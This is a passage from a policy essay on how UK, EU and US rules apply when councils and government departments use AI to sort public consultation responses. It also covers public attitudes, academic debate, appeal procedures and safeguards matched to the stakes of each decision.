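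The fourth principle, conscientious consideration, is the most relevant to AI. The law firm Pinsent Masons, in *How the UK public sector can avoid judicial review*, advises that decision-makers needn't read all of the thousands of responses, but that any AI summary they rely on must be fair and give enough prominence to the most important points. A tool with an excellent F1 score could still fail this test if it left out the fire service's only objection. The firm is interpreting rules that judges developed long before language models existed, so a court could take a stricter or looser view.

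Organised campaigns raise the same issue. The Consultation Institute warns that deleting 500 identical emails risks breaching the fourth principle. It recommends counting every submission, grouping the content, and documenting the method before anyone asks.

Equality law adds a duty to check for bias. In 2020 the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had not taken all reasonable steps to find out whether its facial recognition software was biased. By the same reasoning, a council should find out whether its tool misreads disabled people's comments more often than other people's. Pinsent Masons notes that if somebody sues, a public body must disclose all relevant information about how it reached its decision. That will be difficult for a council that bought a closed product without learning how it works.

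These rules don't require participants to resemble the population, and they don't cover every exercise. In *Secretary of State for Work and Pensions v Eveleigh and others* (2023), the Court of Appeal ruled that the Gunning principles did not apply to a survey the government had used in preparing its disability strategy. Much of AI-assisted deliberation gathers ideas before there is a firm proposal, so the principles could also not apply to it.

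More exercises may soon fall outside the duty. On 31 July 2026 the Cabinet agreed to replace consultation by default with "new and modern forms of public participation", the Consultation Institute (2026) reports. In September, ministers said they wanted to repeal most statutory duties to consult and keep others only by exception. An AI tool found about 7,000 such duties, according to the UK government's *‘Box-ticking’ consultations scrapped to speed up delivery*. The government blames repeated consultations for a seven-year delay in adding folic acid to flour. In *The government’s consultation reforms should concern charities*, Abbott and Fry (2026) argue that the government has drawn the wrong conclusion.

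Ministers also want to limit legitimate expectation, but Consultation Guru's *Can Ministers deliver their ‘Simplification and Agency’ agenda?* (2026) predicts that judges will resist, because breaking a promise to consult often looks unfair. The government promised new guidance on participation for the autumn, and in late October the same blog still described it as forthcoming. If online voting replaces formal consultations, the guidance should extend the duty of conscientious consideration to online votes. Otherwise officials could lawfully pay less attention to the public by changing the format.

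### Transparency records, the EU AI Act and US comment rules

British government departments must publish a record of any algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public. In its record for Consult, DSIT acknowledges legal concerns about using AI while making sure that officials appropriately read and consider all responses, and discloses that the model's reasoning is opaque. But the record dates from May 2025 and describes a tool in early development with a few test users. It doesn't cover the two major consultations on which departments used Consult that year, or the accuracy scores from them.

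A record also can't show what happened in a particular consultation. The final report would have to do that by giving the model's version, the test results and the number of labels that officials changed. Local councils don't have to publish a record. The UK government's *Data and AI Ethics Framework* offers project teams a self-assessment, which is useful for planning but gives the public no way to enforce anything.

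The Supreme Court judge Philip Sales (2025) noted in a lecture that the European Union has a binding AI Act, whereas Britain relies on existing law and regulators. But the Act barely covers consultation software. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, including those for deciding who receives welfare benefits or for influencing how people vote in elections and referendums. Sorting consultation responses is not on the list. These duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027.

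The Act's transparency rules, which it also scheduled for August 2026, are more relevant. Chatbot providers must make sure people know they are talking to a machine. A public body that publishes AI-written text to inform people about matters of public interest must label it, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. An officer who edits and signs an AI-drafted report can therefore leave out the label, even if nobody has checked the comments it is based on.

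In the United States, the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires federal agencies to invite comments on most proposed rules, consider the relevant points and explain the final rule. Courts also expect agencies to respond to significant comments. Comments are not votes, so 20,000 copies of an argument need only one answer, and mass emails do less harm than in a consultation that reports percentages. But if a model misses a comment from the only engineer who spotted a fault in the rule, the agency may face a lawsuit. The Act doesn't apply to state or regional bodies such as the air regulator in southern California.

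| Rule | Data failures | Model failures | Interpretation failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gunning principles | Protect genuine responses from deletion, but don't require a representative group | Require fair consideration, but set no accuracy standard | Bind decision-makers, but not press offices |
| UK equality duty | Doesn't require a representative group | Requires reasonable checks for bias | Barely covered |
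| UK transparency record | Not covered | Discloses methods and tests, but sets no minimum score | Not covered |
| EU AI Act | Not covered | Barely covered for consultation tools | Labels some AI-written text, but doesn't test its claims |
| US comment rules | Don't require commenters to be representative | Require answers to significant points, however the agency finds them | Require reasons for the rule, but don't cover headlines |

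None of these rules would have prevented the false majority on Market Street. It would help to require any public body that publishes a percentage from a consultation to state next to it who took part and how they were recruited.

### What do people want when officials use AI?

The most detailed British evidence is the Department for Transport's *Using AI in consultations and correspondence* (2023). Researchers held three-hour workshops with 71 people in London, Newport and Glasgow, and interviewed nine senior staff from transport organisations and ten people who had recently contacted government.

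Most of the public participants had never answered a consultation. Most were comfortable with AI analysing consultation responses, but they were less comfortable with AI drafting replies to letters, which they thought required empathy. Their support for AI analysis depended on accuracy and human oversight. They saw little value in speed if the results were poor, and some suspected that "efficiency" was a euphemism for job cuts. Some also worried that civil servants would trust the output too much and stop checking it properly, which reasonably describes anchoring.

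The participants drew up six principles. The department should prove the technology works before using it, introduce it slowly, keep monitoring quality, keep people involved and accountable, consider excluding complex cases, and be open about using AI. Some suggested running the tool alongside human analysts on the same responses, which is close to the blind test the department later carried out.

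The transport organisations were more demanding. Their staff put a lot of work into responses and expected a person to consider them properly. They feared that software might leave out an important point because only one respondent had made it. Some doubted that faster analysis would help much, because they blamed delays on ministers who disliked the results.

These findings come from a small group who had just heard the department's case and its proposed safeguards, so they don't show what share of the public would agree. For letters, participants preferred a label stating that a human had "fully checked" the text. A department that reads only a sample of its consultation responses couldn't honestly make that claim.

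More recent evidence comes from an actual consultation. *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026), a blog post by the UK housing ministry (MHCLG), describes how the planning service for Greater Cambridge let respondents opt out of AI summarising. About 5% did, and officers analysed their responses by hand. This suggests that few people object strongly, though some of the other 95% may not have noticed or understood the option.

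An opt-out respects people's wishes and adds little work when so few use it. But it also produces two sets of results from different methods, and people who distrust AI may also distrust the council's plan. The council should therefore have staff label some of the AI-labelled responses by hand, to check whether any difference between the two groups comes from the method.

### How far should public bodies go?

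Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, argue for much wider use of AI in public deliberation. Good deliberative events need trained facilitators, careful sampling and payments to participants, so they rarely include more than a few hundred people. Language models could prompt people to reflect, summarise thousands of contributions and keep discussions civil, at little extra cost per person. People would still form the judgements themselves. Enríquez et al. favour AI that finds agreement in what people wrote, but consider it risky for AI to write a consensus for them. They call on policymakers to fund AI tools for deliberation as public infrastructure and require openness about their use.

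The low cost per person does not include checking. At the median speed, the second phase of the Pathways to Work reviews would have taken about 370 hours, and a proper blind review would take longer. This is still far less than 25 analysts working for three months, so the economic case still holds, but a budget that covers only the software leaves no money for finding its mistakes. Enríquez and colleagues accept that the evidence shows the components can work in carefully designed settings, not that they already work reliably everywhere.

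Lazar and Manuali (2025), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, want to keep language models well away from formal decisions. They argue that people who lose a political contest need a reason to accept the result. A majority vote gives them one because everyone can understand the procedure and see who lost, whereas a language model's verdict does not because nobody can fully inspect how the model reached it or rule out manipulation. Lazar and Manuali therefore want procedures for settling conflicts to be fair, simple, secure, transparent and open to challenge.

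The two papers agree more than their titles suggest. Enríquez and colleagues accept the rule about formal decisions, and Lazar and Manuali agree that models could help governments learn from public submissions once researchers have worked out what a good summary requires and can test for it. But Lazar and Manuali think a machine should meet a higher standard than a person. Officials can be held responsible for their mistakes, and the biases of many analysts tend to cancel out, while one model can repeat the same bias in every consultation.

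A defender of AI could reply that the old method is also opaque, because nobody can rerun an official's reading of 10,000 letters. A department can save every label that a model assigns and let outsiders test them, and the official who signs the report remains responsible for it. Human analysts are also inconsistent. In DSIT's early test of Consult, two policy advisers chose the same themes only 62% of the time. Human biases won't cancel out if all the analysts use the same flawed list of themes.

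The worry about repeated bias is harder to answer. DSIT plans to offer Consult across government in 2027, so if the tool tends to misread sarcasm, for example, the same error could affect hundreds of consultations a year. Independent testers should therefore examine each new version before departments switch to it.

Weinberg argues in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* (Carnegie Endowment, 2026) that the tools already exist but public bodies lack the staff, procurement rules, audit capacity and legal frameworks to govern them. An agency with few technical staff writes a vague specification, the vendor interprets it loosely, and the agency then either waives its right to audit the algorithm or audits it badly. Weinberg proposes international certification, like the standards for election technology, and independent tests that would disqualify any tool worse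 than human analysts at preserving dissenting and rare views.

The tools are less finished than this argument implies. More council staff wouldn't have stopped Polis from reporting at least two opinion groups, or made the summaries in the study of minority opinions fairer. Certification can also go out of date quickly, because a vendor may change the underlying model several times a year. Strict requirements might also lead a small council to stop consulting the public.

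A national body could solve part of this by testing each version of the common tools and publishing the scores, including separate ones for rare views. A council would then only need to label a sample of its own responses and compare its participants with the census. The council's contract should give it the right to inspect the settings, export all the data, and be told about faults and model changes before the next consultation. Without those rights, even a council with plenty of experts can't carry out half the checks in the table at the start of this section.

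### How could a participant appeal?

According to DSIT's record, Consult has no appeals process because the tool makes no decisions. This reasoning is too narrow. A wrong label doesn't take away anyone's benefits, but a person whose response officials remove or misread may have lost their only chance to influence the outcome. Members of the public can complain to the department that ran the consultation, but most never will, because they have no way of learning about the mistake.

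A workable process could begin by giving Market Street residents a receipt code when they submit a comment on the website, even if they comment anonymously. Once the sorting is finished, they could enter the code to see whether the council counted the comment, grouped it with a campaign or set it aside, and which themes the software assigned. Consult's model already produces a reason for each theme it assigns, so departments could show those reasons too.

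The resident then has two weeks to object, and an officer who wasn't involved in the original sorting decides. The officer can restore the comment, change its themes or explain why the original sorting was right. This must all happen before councillors receive the report. Weinberg similarly wants participants to review AI summaries before they reach decision-makers. If 2% of the 1,500 people who commented objected and each objection took 15 minutes to review, the reviews would take seven and a half hours.

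When an appeal succeeds, the council should search for similar errors. If a shopkeeper shows that the software filed a comment about deliveries under "parking", the officer should check other comments that mention lorries or loading. Otherwise the council would correct one label and leave the other 179 wrong. The search also helps people who are less confident with websites and official language, since they are less likely to appeal.

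Appeals against removal need some protection from bots, since whoever sent 90,000 fake entries could also send 90,000 appeals. The council could post a code to each appellant's address, or offer a phone call to people who can't receive post. It should tell appellants the general reason their entries were removed, such as "many identical entries from one connection", but not the exact threshold, which would help the next bot operator.

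Someone whose name appears on a comment they never sent needs a way to have it removed or made anonymous. The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal advisory agency, recommended in 2021 that agencies allow this, even after the comment deadline. For this to work, an agency has to contact the named senders, because few people search public records for comments they didn't write.

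Appeals on a voting platform have to be quick. If a moderator rejects the statement "Keep Market Street open" in the first week and restores it in the fourth, most participants will have left before they can vote on it. The platform should tell the author about the rejection immediately, give a reason, and have a second moderator answer any appeal within a day or so.

The courts are a poor substitute for any of this. A claimant in England usually has three months at most to seek judicial review, and often only six weeks in planning cases. A case is expensive, and the judge examines whether the decision was lawful, not whether each comment was labelled correctly. Data protection law may let people see what a public body has recorded about them, but, as Pinsent Masons points out, its special rules on automated decisions apply only where no human is involved. Even a perfect appeals process can't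 help people who never heard about the consultation, so it doesn't replace comparing respondents with the population.

### Matching duties to the stakes

A council that only wants ideas for a park needs few safeguards. It should disclose that it uses AI, keep the original comments, have someone read a sample and let people see how the software sorted their suggestions. It doesn't need to check identities. If only 60 people write in, an officer should simply read every comment.

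If the council publishes percentages or uses them to choose between options, it should also compare participants with the population, test the tool blind, report doubtful entries separately and hear appeals before the decision. A six-month trial closure of Market Street needs less certainty than a permanent one, because the council can reverse it.

Some decisions, such as cutting a disability benefit or closing a care home, could seriously harm particular people. For these decisions, the public body should also survey a random sample, have staff read every response from the people affected, and pay an outside auditor to check the analysis.

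When the public's choice is binding, no language model should count the votes, predict missing ones or rewrite the question after voting starts. The organisers need a list of eligible voters, a secret ballot, a counting rule published in advance and a recount that anyone can follow. AI could still translate the information leaflet or help people find the arguments on each side, provided both campaigns can check the text.

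The stakes can also rise after an exercise has ended, as they did when Warren County cited Bowling Green's results to seek federal money for its riverfront. A public body that wants to use old results for a bigger decision should first do the checks that decision requires. If it can't, for example because it never recorded who took part, it can still describe the riverfront as a popular suggestion but should leave out the 80% figure.
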